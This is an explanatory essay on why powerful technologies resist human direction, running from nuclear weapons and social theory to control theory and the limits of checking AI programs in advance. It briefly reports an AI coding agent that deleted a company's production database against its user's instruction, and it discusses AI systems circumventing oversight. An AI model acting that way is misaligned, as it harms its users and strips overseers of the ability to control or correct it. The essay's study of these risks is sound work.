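# Why powerful technologies resist human direction

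## What it means to control a technology, and to lose control of it

People who build powerful technologies try to decide what those technologies will do, who will have them and what will change as a result, but they often fail. Physicists and engineers had this problem with nuclear weapons, and developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have had it too. It is still an open question whether the problem is common to powerful technologies in general or only to some of them, and what people can usefully do if full control is impossible.

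John von Neumann (1955) discussed both controlling technology and losing control of it in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine. Von Neumann was a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. His computer MANIAC played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb, and he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when he wrote the essay.

### Von Neumann's argument

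Since the eighteenth century, industry had supplied more energy, easier control of people and machines, and faster communication. Von Neumann thought that firms, armies and states had mostly used faster techniques to do larger things over larger areas in the same time, because human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most processes. New territory and ever larger political units absorbed the resulting tensions. But the earth is finite, and by the middle of the twentieth century room to expand was running out. His evidence was mainly military. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to take a major defeat without collapsing, and he expected existing nations soon to be as unstable in war as Manhattan Island would have been against the weapons of 1900.

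The crisis, he wrote, "does not arise from accidental events or human errors", so more careful operators would not end it. He also rejected bans on particular technologies, for three reasons. First, useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them for long; officials who tried to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps five years. Second, a ban would have to hold worldwide, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made the ban necessary. Third, prohibiting invention went against the whole outlook of industrial civilisation. He considered this third reason the most important, and it is also the easiest to check, because people have held some technologies back.

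Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that the wish would last, because the revulsion after 1914–18 had not survived the next serious crisis. He thought any search for "automatically safe channels" for progress would end in frustration, and the only safeguard he offered was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". The post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who read this as the smartest man in the world admitting that he was not sure what to do. That reading is partly fair. Von Neumann gave no method for telling which small decisions are correct, and his advice only works if mistakes are survivable and show up early enough to correct. He asked whether people could adjust fast enough, and his most hopeful answer was that the species had come through similar tests before.

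His own forecasts support his warning that most first guesses about technological change are wrong. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that governments would probably be intervening in the climate on a large scale, but neither happened. In the same essay, he remarked that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. People did go on to change the climate, but as a by-product of burning fuel rather than deliberately, as he had imagined.

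### Three things people want to control

Arguments about control go wrong when people mean different things by it. Control of a device means getting a particular weapon, machine or AI system to do what its operators intend. Control of a technology's course means deciding whether it is developed and used, how fast, by whom and for what. A society has control of its future when its members can still choose what they want and bring it about.

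A technology "resists" direction when what happens differs from what people intend. The cause may be physics, markets or the choices of other people, and the word does not imply that the technology has a will. Some AI systems do behave as if they had goals, but one can describe that behaviour without assuming that they want anything.

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. Training is an automatic process that repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the model's outputs score better on examples or tasks. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out work over many steps, with tools such as a browser or a command line. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues objectives other than those its developers or users intended.

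The world of 1955 shows that a country can control its own devices without controlling the technology as a whole. Even if every American bomb had done exactly what its crew intended, the United States could not have decided who else would have bombs. Von Neumann noted that Britain was then acquiring its own. He also called the neutral countries militarily defenceless, since they had no bombs and their survival depended on other countries' weapons, even when those weapons worked as intended.

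Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite an AI coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user lost control of the device, but regaining control was simple, and nobody lost the ability to decide how AI develops or how society should live. A society could also lose control of its future while keeping control of its devices and of how AI develops. Its members might freely choose to adopt AI systems that all do as they ask, but hand over so many decisions that in the end nobody can follow those decisions or take them back.

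An accident with a weapon is weak evidence of whether governments could have stopped an arms race. Similarly, a perfectly obedient AI system would not show that a society still controls the direction of AI.

### Setting goals and getting them

Many writers on loss of control never explain what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals", provided the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, which nobody can win reliably. The paper calls whoever sets the goals an entity, which may be a person, a company, a state or a loose community, and calls whatever the entity uses to reach those goals a system.

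An entity needs four things to be in control. Take an office manager who wants the building to stay within two degrees of 20°C.

- The manager must be able to set the goal, and to change it when circumstances change.
- The heating needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heat on or off, and then the cycle starts again.
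- The equipment must have enough variety of response for the disturbances it will meet. A heater with no cooling unit cannot deal with a heatwave, however good its thermostat. This is requisite variety, a principle from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that has an exact mathematical form.
- The goals of the parts must serve the goal of the whole. A parcel company depends on drivers who want to arrive on time at the right addresses.

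Each of these can fail separately, and AI can cause the failure without taking control of anything. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people generated with AI. The court's goal and procedures are intact, but there are now more disturbances than it can respond to. By contrast, when an Air Canada chatbot gave customers discounts against company policy, a part of the system was working towards something the company did not want.

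Control in this sense also varies by degree and viewpoint. An entity may lose control over a minor goal but keep it over a major one, and one group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. Whether humans have lost control therefore depends on which humans are meant, and control at what level.

Chin and colleagues discuss the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who do not accept that control of this kind exists. They hold that outsiders can disturb a complex social system but not command it, and they recommend "attunement" instead, which means watching how the system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues answer that this is already close to what they mean by control, since an entity can steer others through constraints and incentives without giving orders. They seem to be right about the mechanisms. If so, the common contrast between controlling a technology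 and adapting to it is too sharp. Someone who notices effects as they appear and corrects course is running a control loop, and von Neumann's small, correct decisions would count as control if they worked. The remaining dispute is over how much one can fix in advance and whether corrections arrive in time.

Another objection, which Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee, is that people cannot lose control they never had. This objection is weak when applied to devices, because operators do direct most machines most of the time, but it is serious when applied to the course of a technology. Anyone who claims that humanity is losing control of AI's course would need to show that someone once had it.

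The definition leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to context, and losses of control in this sense have admittedly existed for a long time. It is useful for identifying what failed in a given case, but it does not establish which failures ought to alarm a government.

### What policy documents count as losing control

Officials need a narrower definition, and two have the broadest backing. The first comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks) on which more than 100 independent experts advised. As quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), it says loss of control means that one or more such systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The second comes from the European Union's Code of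 Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. It covers risks from humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025).

Read literally, the Code's wording covers the deleted database, since the user could not reliably direct the system, but the Safety Report's wording does not, because recovery was easy. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, given that the Code lists loss of control among "systemic" risks with a significant impact on the EU market. Stix and colleagues also noted that the Safety Report's 2025 wording, "no clear path to regaining control", left it unclear whether cases where recovery is very hard but possible would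 count. The 2026 wording includes them.

Both definitions concern control of AI systems. Chin and colleagues ask instead whether people can still get what they want. By that standard, a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook does not control what he eats for dinner. The Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of loss of control for AI in the Chinese literature. It describes this as either a thing no longer working according to rules or human will, or people losing the ability to steer and manage it.

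*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misalignment from loss of control. A system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain under their control, but developers may also control a misaligned system if their safeguards are good enough. Misalignment is therefore a reason to expect trouble, but finding it in a system does not establish that anyone has lost control. Loss of control does not establish misalignment either. Barrett and colleagues, who borrow a method of hazard analysis from safety engineering, point out that every AI component can operate exactly as its makers trained it while the larger system drifts into a dangerous state.

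Writers on AI policy also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss, an AI system gets around or opposes human oversight. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions, because of competition or trust in the system, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. Passive loss can happen gradually and doesn't require a misaligned system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise describes loss of control as likely to emerge gradually rather than all at once.

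Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control by severity, meaning how many people are harmed and how much, and persistence, meaning how hard the loss is to stop. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and human extinction is the main example. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Deleting the database caused far less damage than that.

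Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of these were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation. The scale provides useful vocabulary, but it is rougher than its two-axis graph suggests, because Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence and used the same economic estimate for both measures. The graph therefore has no separate place for a disaster that is terrible but brief, or mild but permanent. They also excluded the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its cost was too uncertain to estimate, and Uuk and colleagues likewise exclude passive loss from their review. The best-organised evidence on AI is therefore about active loss, which may not be the more likely kind.

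### Kinds of evidence

Questions about controlling technology require more than one kind of evidence. Social theory can describe how competition and dependence remove choices that nobody meant to give up, but a plausible mechanism may still have little effect in practice. Theorems from control theory and computer science are stronger within their limits. They can prove that no controller of a certain kind will succeed, but they apply only where real institutions and machines meet their assumptions. Arguments for planning ahead or for correcting course depend on how early people can know a technology's effects, which is an empirical question.

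Nuclear technology is the fullest case of a dangerous technology whose makers recorded their intentions, so we can compare what they wanted with what happened. Its accidents and false alarms show how well people controlled the devices, and the spread of weapons shows how well they controlled the technology's course. But we can support or refute a claim about powerful technologies in general only by comparing nuclear technology with others, including those that governments restrained or whose problems they corrected late.

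For AI, experimenters can vary one condition and see whether training produces the behaviour that designers wanted, but it is hard to apply the results outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies, on systems available up to mid-2025, and none did well on whether its findings would hold in real use. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. Incidents with agents outside the laboratory are partly free of this limitation because they happen in real use. They show that a failure can happen, though rarely how often, and an incident that engineers contain within days is poor evidence about failures that nobody could contain. There is no record of such failures yet, only the judgement of experts, and surveys measure what those experts believe.

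## How competition and dependence take choices away

Some social theorists think that nobody steers the course of technology, even though people make every decision along the way. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, wrote about *la technique*, the search for the most efficient method in every part of life, from factory work to administration. He claimed that a person picking between two techniques hardly chooses at all, because he will always take the more efficient one and a machine could do the same. Taken literally, this is false, since people often prefer a slower or more expensive method. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) took up Ellul's question more carefully and tried to explain how people could keep making choices and still get results they had not intended.

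### Drift

Winner called one such process technological drift. People adopt many technologies, each for its own narrow reasons, and the technologies then affect one another and society in ways that nobody planned. Suppose a badly built oil tanker breaks up on the rocks. One person designed the ship and another bought it, but nobody chose the arrangement of trade, law and engineering that led to the wreck.

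His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt reindeer herders of northern Finland in the 1960s. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the area for fishing trips, and herders soon saw that it would speed up their work. They could finish the annual roundup in one operation and no longer had to stay close to their animals all winter. Without that contact, tame reindeer went wild, and only organised groups on snowmobiles could round them up. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. The machines also cost cash to buy and run, so many families sold their animals and gave up herding. The community had been highly egalitarian, but it soon had clear winners and losers.

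The herders chose the snowmobile and got the faster herding they wanted, but they did not choose its other effects. Refusing must have become harder with each family that adopted one, because a herder on skis could hardly manage reindeer that had gone wild. This was one small community, so the case shows that drift can happen but not how common it is. Pelto thought that neither technology nor culture alone explained the outcome, since a lot depended on the abilities of individual herders.

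Winner thought drift was a problem for theories of democracy that assume people notice a threat to their interests, organise and bargain. People often learn that they had something to lose only after they have lost it, and by then they can only ask for compensation.

### When people's aims change to fit the technology

Drift leaves people wanting what they wanted before, but in other cases their wants change too. Winner called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His example was American school testing. The tests were supposed to measure education, but computers could score only what pupils marked in pencil on an answer sheet, and teachers and pupils began to work towards what the tests could measure. By the 1970s some educators feared that pupils were writing worse because multiple-choice tests did not examine writing. Teachers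 had told the College Board, which ran the main university entrance tests, that schools would not value writing unless the Board tested it. People could respond to the problem, but it took nearly thirty years for the Board to add an essay to its main test, in 2005, and it later dropped the essay.

An organisation can also outlive its purpose. After NASA had landed people on the moon, it proposed a space shuttle, missions to the planets and a new kind of aircraft. Winner thought every proposal rested on the same argument, that the country should not break up a large team of skilled people and their equipment. He writes of systems that seek missions, but people do the seeking, because their jobs, contracts and cities depend on the organisation. He suggested that a society that thinks such an organisation is important enough will support any new purpose that keeps it going, regardless of that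 purpose's value. This claim is too strong, because NASA's share of federal spending fell steeply after the mid-1960s, and in 1971 Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, one of Winner's own examples.

Winner is more convincing on why markets and governments often fail to direct large organisations. He argued that the people who are supposed to set an organisation's goals often depend on it too much to change those goals. A big firm can buy its suppliers, use its size to dictate prices to smaller firms, or sign long contracts that take its sales out of the market. Industries also often dominate the commissions that regulate them. Winner did not say that customers and voters have no influence, and he accepted evidence that markets affect what people invent.

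The historian Thomas Hughes added that this dependence grows as a technology ages, which he called technological momentum. While a technology is new, people can shape it fairly easily. Later, factories, trained staff, regulations and customers all depend on it, and changing it means writing off much of what people have invested. American cities that spread out to suit the car, for example, are hard to turn into places where people can walk to work. If Hughes is right, people have the most control over a technology before they know much about what it will do.

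### What close histories show

From the 1980s, many historians and sociologists of technology rejected this way of thinking. They are known as constructivists because they hold that people construct technologies through their choices and disputes. When they examined how particular machines came about, they found that the machines were shaped by people with different interests and ideas, who often disagreed about what a machine was for, rather than by a force called "technology".

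The bicycle is the constructivists' standard example. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described how athletic young men liked the high-wheeled penny-farthing because it was fast and daring, while other people thought it was dangerous. Makers first offered air-filled tyres to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists scorned them until riders who used them began to win races. The low bicycle with two equal wheels became the standard only after years of such disagreements. Histories like these are good evidence that nobody could have known the design in advance, but weaker evidence on whether people could have done without cheap personal transport, which the constructivists rarely asked.

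The constructivists also had a political reason for their view, which was that calling a technology inevitable excuses the people building it and discourages everyone else from objecting. Dotson (2015) writes that scholars of technology widely recognise an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics now make the same objection to companies that present advanced AI as certain to arrive, but such objections don't show that a claim of inevitability is false.

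### Competition between groups

In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to reconcile the two sides. Opponents of determinism used to say that technology only opens a door and nobody has to go through it. Dafoe's answer, as he put it in a 2025 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, was that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one of them uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group, even if none of them likes the result.

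In Dafoe's account, competition limits people more as their plans get larger. A few people can build almost anything they like for a while. To spread it, they need money and have to avoid too much opposition. A whole society's way of life has to survive economic rivals and, eventually, military ones. Competition can also affect decisions before it happens. A government may change its policies for fear of a war that never comes, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane.

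This explains how military competition could matter in peacetime, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a government adopts a weapon without an apparent enemy, Dafoe can say it had anticipated a threat, and a critic can say its leaders simply believed in military greatness. Dafoe accepts this difficulty. He also accepts that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, although he thinks fear of falling behind a rival still influences governments.

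Dafoe qualifies his theory because he thinks determinism holds better at large scales and constructivism at small ones. He noticed that scholars who study events closely usually conclude that individuals and ideas matter, while those who study long periods usually find trends that nobody seems to control. This difference could just come from their methods. Dafoe compares the scholars to people studying water. Those who have seen wind and stones make ripples might laugh at someone who says the moon raises the sea, especially if he cannot explain how, but the tides are real. Both sides could likewise be right about different things. For example, riders' tastes might settle the shape of a bicycle but not whether transport gets faster. The comparison does not show that similar large-scale forces shape history, though, and nobody can predict what states will do as precisely as sailors can predict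 high water, which they can time to within minutes.

Dafoe's main case is Japan, which resisted the competition for a long time. Under the Tokugawa regime, which lasted about 250 years, it had little contact with the outside world. The government gathered its gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japanese craftsmen went on making matchlock guns, so Dafoe overstates the loss when he says that Japan lost the technology altogether, but its weapons did fall far behind those of the West. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, demanded trade and said he would return in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders sent people to the West to learn all they could about its industry.

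Japan could keep its way of life only while stronger countries left it alone. They did so for more than two centuries, and the sea gave Japan protection that a country on the Asian mainland would not have had. Countries also responded differently to Western warships. China faced them in the First Opium War, more than a decade before Japan did, but industrialised much more slowly. So even in the clearest case, competition removed one option but did not determine what people would do next.

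Cost can end an option in a similar way. Dafoe cites Hughes's history of electricity in Britain, where small local power stations suited the country's attachment to local government. Britain kept them until they had become too expensive and then moved to a national grid. (Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament ordered the grid in 1926.)

### An illustration with growth rates

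A modest advantage in growth can build up over time. Suppose that two societies start with economies of equal size and that only one adopts a new technology. If the adopter then grows at 4% a year and the other at 2%, the adopter's economy will be (1.04/1.02)^*t* times the size of the other after *t* years. It will be about 2.6 times as large after 50 years and 7.0 times as large after 100, which raises the adopter's share of their combined output from 50% to about 73% and then 87%.

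After a century, the economy of the society that refused is still about seven times its original size. That society loses choices only if the richer one can use its lead against it, for example by outspending it on weapons or buying up its land. The difference in growth must also last. If the society that refused changed course after ten years and both then grew at 4%, the first adopter's share of their combined economy would stop rising at about 55%.

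The result would not hold if the two societies agreed to limit the technology and checked that both kept to the agreement. It would also fail if the society that refused the technology had a niche where the other's strength counted for little, as Japan did before steamships. Adoption might also cause accidents or unrest that ended the adopter's 4% growth. Governments have held some technologies back despite competition, although the nuclear arms race is the usual example of competition they could not escape.

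### Does competition speed up adoption?

Dafoe's cases cannot show how strong the pressure usually is. Milner and Solstad tried to measure it in *Technological Change and the International System*. They reasoned that when power is spread more evenly among states, more states can hope to win a dispute, so governments have more reason to fear one. Adopting new technology usually hurts some existing industry, which lobbies against it, but a government that fears a dispute should be more willing to overrule the lobby.

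They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year, they calculated the growth in the number of units per person. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not look like a failure to modernise. To measure how concentrated power was, they combined each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use into an index. It is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything.

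They then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate the effect of how concentrated power was while allowing for other factors, including war, civil war, how democratic a country was, and how much nearby countries used the technology. On average, use of a technology grew by 4.26% a year. When power was less concentrated by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the model predicted growth of 5.6% a year. That is about 31% faster, so use would double roughly four years sooner.

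Two further results fit the explanation. Changes in the concentration of power helped predict later adoption, but adoption did not help predict later changes in concentration. The effect also grew by about a fifth when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign enemy.

Sweden's railways suggest how this might work inside a government. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways, and attempts to build them with private money had failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament decided on large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. People already knew that railways could move troops, so the new factor was the urgency of defence.

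The statistical result is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The main model has 82,567 observations, but every country faces the same concentration of power in a given year, so that variable has fewer than 200 separate values. The relationship remained when Milner and Solstad averaged the data across all countries for each year, but with one value for each of 188 consecutive years, some other slow change might explain both trends. They acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to separate, partly because a state's power depends on the technology it uses. The result held when they removed steel and energy from their measure of power.

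The study measures how fast countries adopted technologies, not whether they could have refused them. It supports Dafoe's claim that competition pushes governments towards adoption. But Sweden's parliament held back state railways for a quarter of a century while the country felt safe, so competition evidently rises and falls, and domestic opponents of a technology can win when it is low.

### Gradual disempowerment

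In all these cases, governments and employers still needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI removed that need. They give a detailed account of passive loss of control, which requires no misaligned system. They argue that AI could weaken two of the reasons economies and states serve people: people vote and choose what to buy, and economies and states can't run without them.

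In the economy, the process would begin with firms replacing some of their staff with AI to save money. Rivals that keep their staff would lose business. As more firms switch to AI, wages would become a smaller part of national income. Workers would then have less bargaining power, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want to buy. People might still be richer than before, like the slower society in the growth example, but they would have less say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, businesses run by AI would outbid people for land and energy, and many people would struggle to afford necessities.

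Culture has always needed people to create it and pass it on, so customs that ruined their followers tended to die out, although some lasted a long time. If AI systems write much of what people read and become their companions and advisers, ideas could spread because they hold attention or suit the systems' owners. These ideas could also spread before people find out what harm they do.

Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even people without a vote have had some influence, because they could refuse to work or fight. If most tax came from AI businesses and AI systems did the work of officials, police and troops, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since their rulers depend less on taxes from the population and are often less accountable to it. A government that wanted to keep people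 in these jobs would have the same problem as the firm that kept its staff, because rival governments might gain an advantage by replacing their workers with AI.

People can normally use one of these institutions to correct another. Voters can tax a rich industry, for example, and public opinion can restrain a government. Kulveit and colleagues fear that all of them would weaken together. AI businesses would have the money to influence politicians and the media, and a public that depended on AI for information might not notice what it was losing.

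History gives some reason to doubt Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Machines have been taking over human tasks for two centuries, and people have kept finding other work that machines could not do. The argument depends on AI, unlike earlier machines, also being able to do the new work, and more cheaply than people. If people kept an important role that AI could not fill, they would also keep some bargaining power.

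People can also have influence without working. Pensioners and landlords live on what they own, and if everyone owned a share of the AI businesses, falling wages would matter much less. But owners depend on the state to enforce their rights, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to need its citizens less. People would probably have to secure their shares while they still had the power to demand them. If only a few people owned the businesses, those few might stay in control while everyone else lost it, which would be closer to tyranny than to humanity losing control. Even these owners would be under pressure to delegate more and more decisions to AI to keep up with one another.

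In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that competition would push firms into giving up control. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, with more and more people employed to supervise it, and they argue that poorly controlled AI is bad for business. Self-driving car companies with poor safety records, for instance, have fallen behind. This is a good answer to the fear that firms will delegate carelessly, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about AI that works so well that a human supervisor is just an extra cost.

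A more hopeful objection is that AI systems loyal to their users would warn them about all this and help them organise. Warnings alone would not be enough, because firms and governments can understand a competitive trap and still be unable to escape it. But AI might also make it easier to negotiate agreements and check that others are keeping them, which would reduce the competition itself. This seems a better reason for hope, although nobody knows whether such tools would arrive while people still had enough power to insist on using them.

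## What control requires, according to control theory and computability

Some limits on control are mathematical. Engineers and computer scientists have proved that a controller with too few responses, or one that acts on old information, must fail under certain conditions, however careful the people in charge are. Such a proof has no exceptions when its assumptions hold, but only observation can show whether a real institution or AI system meets them.

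### Having enough responses

W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He used "variety" to mean the number of distinct possibilities. The law assumes that no single response turns two different disturbances into the same result. A controller then cannot reduce the number of different results below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To get the same result every time, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

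Consider again the office manager who wants to keep the building within two degrees of 20°C. Suppose the heating is either off or on, and turning it on warms the building by 3°C.

| Weather | Heating off | Heating on | Closest the manager can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 14°C | 17°C | 17°C (too cold) |
| Cold | 17°C | 20°C | 20°C |
| Mild | 20°C | 23°C | 20°C |
| Hot | 23°C | 26°C | 23°C (too warm) |

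With four kinds of weather and two settings, the building will have at least two different temperatures, and a manager who aims for 20°C will get three. Adding a stronger setting that raises the temperature by 6°C and a cooler that lowers it by 3°C would give the manager four responses, enough to keep the building at 20°C in all four kinds of weather.

The law gives only a minimum. Four settings do not help a manager who cannot tell what the weather is. The minimum also depends on the goal. A manager who accepted anything from 17°C to 23°C could manage with the original two settings, because the same setting would then work for several kinds of weather.

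Ashby's law counts only the disturbances that call for different responses, not everything that goes on inside a machine. It therefore does not prove that humans cannot control anything more complicated than themselves, though people sometimes cite it as proof. One person with one switch can handle every fault in a factory full of equipment if stopping the equipment is always an acceptable response. But an opponent that, unlike the factory, kept finding new ways around the switch would keep adding disturbances, and the controller would have to add responses or remove some of the opponent's options.

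The design theorist Ranulph Glanville made a stronger claim, that strict control of even modest systems exceeds the computational limits of the planet. Fischer (2018) reviewed the debate about this claim in *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*. Such claims start from how fast possibilities multiply. A panel of 400 lamps, each on or off, has about 10^120 patterns, while by one well-known estimate a computer as heavy as the Earth could have processed only about 10^93 bits in the Earth's lifetime. Listing every pattern is therefore infeasible, but control often doesn't require it. Someone who wants all the lamps off can use 400 switches, one after another. This is consistent with Ashby's law, because the switches have as many combined settings as the lamps have patterns.

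Adding responses can create new problems. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a paradox in which adding technical controls to an AI system makes the whole system more complex and leaves people with less control than they hoped for. Ashby's law cannot show how often this happens, because it covers the number of responses but not their drawbacks.

### Correcting too late

A controller may have the right response but use it too late. Chin and colleagues treat too little time to react as one form of insufficient variety. A short equation shows why lateness matters so much when the thing to be controlled is growing:

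*x*(*t*+1) = *g*·*x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*−*d*)

Here *x* is the gap between how things are and how people want them to be. It is positive when there is too much of something and negative when there is too little. Time, *t*, is counted in periods, which could be hours or years. Without correction, the gap is multiplied by *g* every period. People apply a correction of strength *k*, based on a reading of the gap that is *d* periods old. The correction works if the gap shrinks towards zero.

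Suppose the gap grows by 20% per period, so *g* = 1.2. These are the strengths of correction that work:

| Delay in periods | Values of *k* that work |
|---|---|
| 0 | between 0.2 and 2.2 |
| 1 | between 0.2 and 1 |
| 2 | between 0.2 and about 0.57 |
| 3 | between 0.2 and about 0.37 |
| 4 | between 0.2 and about 0.27 |
| 5 | none |

A correction below 0.2 is too weak to keep up with the growth. Above the upper limit, people overreact to outdated measurements. A correction of 1.2 removes the whole gap in one period if there is no delay, but makes things worse if there is a delay of one period. If the gap was 100 in the last period and is 120 now, the next six values are about 24, −115, −167, −62, 126 and 226. The gap has nearly closed after one period, but people are still responding to the 120 they measured before, so they push far past the target and then have to come back.

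In general, a workable value of *k* exists only if *g* is below (*d*+1)/*d*, which means that growth per period multiplied by the delay must be less than one. At 20% growth the delay can be at most four periods, and at 10% at most nine. Because this limit depends only on the product, halving growth helps as much as halving the delay. A government that cannot speed up its regulators could instead slow down what they regulate.

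The limit applies to a simple controller that reacts to a single old reading. A better controller can use *g* and a record of its own corrections to calculate the present gap from that reading, then respond to the present gap. In a perfectly predictable system, this cancels out the delay, however long it is. But an unexpected change after the last reading goes undetected for *d* periods, and its effect grows in the meantime. With 20% growth and a delay of five periods, the effect is about 2.5 times its original size when it is detected. An error in the estimate of *g* also makes the prediction worse as the delay gets longer. A technology that surprises people therefore needs faster correction or slower growth than one they understand.

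Control can be easier or harder in practice than in the equation. Growth often slows as markets fill up, which makes control easier. But the equation allows corrections of any size, while real regulators have limited staff and powers. It also treats every gap as reversible, although some damage can't be undone.

For AI, nobody has good numbers for such an equation. *Human-controllable AI* gives the example of managers who review a fast-changing system once a day and can only recognise afterwards what it has done. Whether a daily review is too slow depends on how much the system changes in a day and how much of that change the managers expected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar worry as a gap between what AI systems can do and how well people and institutions can control them. It acknowledges that neither has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap does not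 by itself show that control is inadequate.

### Checking programs in advance

Delay would matter less if people could check a system before running it, but computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no method of checking works for every program.

Alan Turing proved that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that applies the checker to its own code and does the opposite of the result. If the checker's answer is "stops", the program runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

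*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2016, published in a journal in 2021), applies Turing's result on the halting problem to AI. It argues that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. Any program can be run in a sealed simulation, where it can do no harm, with an added instruction to do something harmful once it stops. The combined program does harm exactly when the original one stops. A procedure that could always predict harm could therefore also decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

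The proof is sound, but it depends very little on superintelligence, and people have lived with the same limit since the first computers. By a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever print a particular word, and the same holds for almost any other question about what programs do.

The result rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but engineers usually want to know about one program, which they can design to be easy to check. A program that adds two numbers and then stops, for example, is harmless in itself. A checker can also be allowed to return "unknown", and a cautious developer can refuse to run any program that has not passed. This would block some harmless programs, but it is consistent with Turing's result. Anyone can also find out whether a program will stop within a million steps by running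 it for that many steps.

Engineers have verified useful software this way. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly twenty person-years. Advanced AI would be much harder to verify. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and nobody has written a mathematical definition of harm that covers what might happen in the outside world. These obstacles are serious but practical, and the proof about all programs does not show that people can never overcome them.

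Alfonseca and colleagues also review the philosopher Nick Bostrom's collection of ways to control a superintelligence. Some limit what the system can do, for example by sealing it off, running it on poor hardware or shutting it down if it becomes too dangerous. Others try to shape its goals. None of these requires a perfect test for all programs, but people who plan to shut down a dangerous system have to recognise the danger in time.

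### Goals that leave something out

A system can also follow its instructions exactly and still produce a bad result because the instructions left something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that this must happen under certain conditions.

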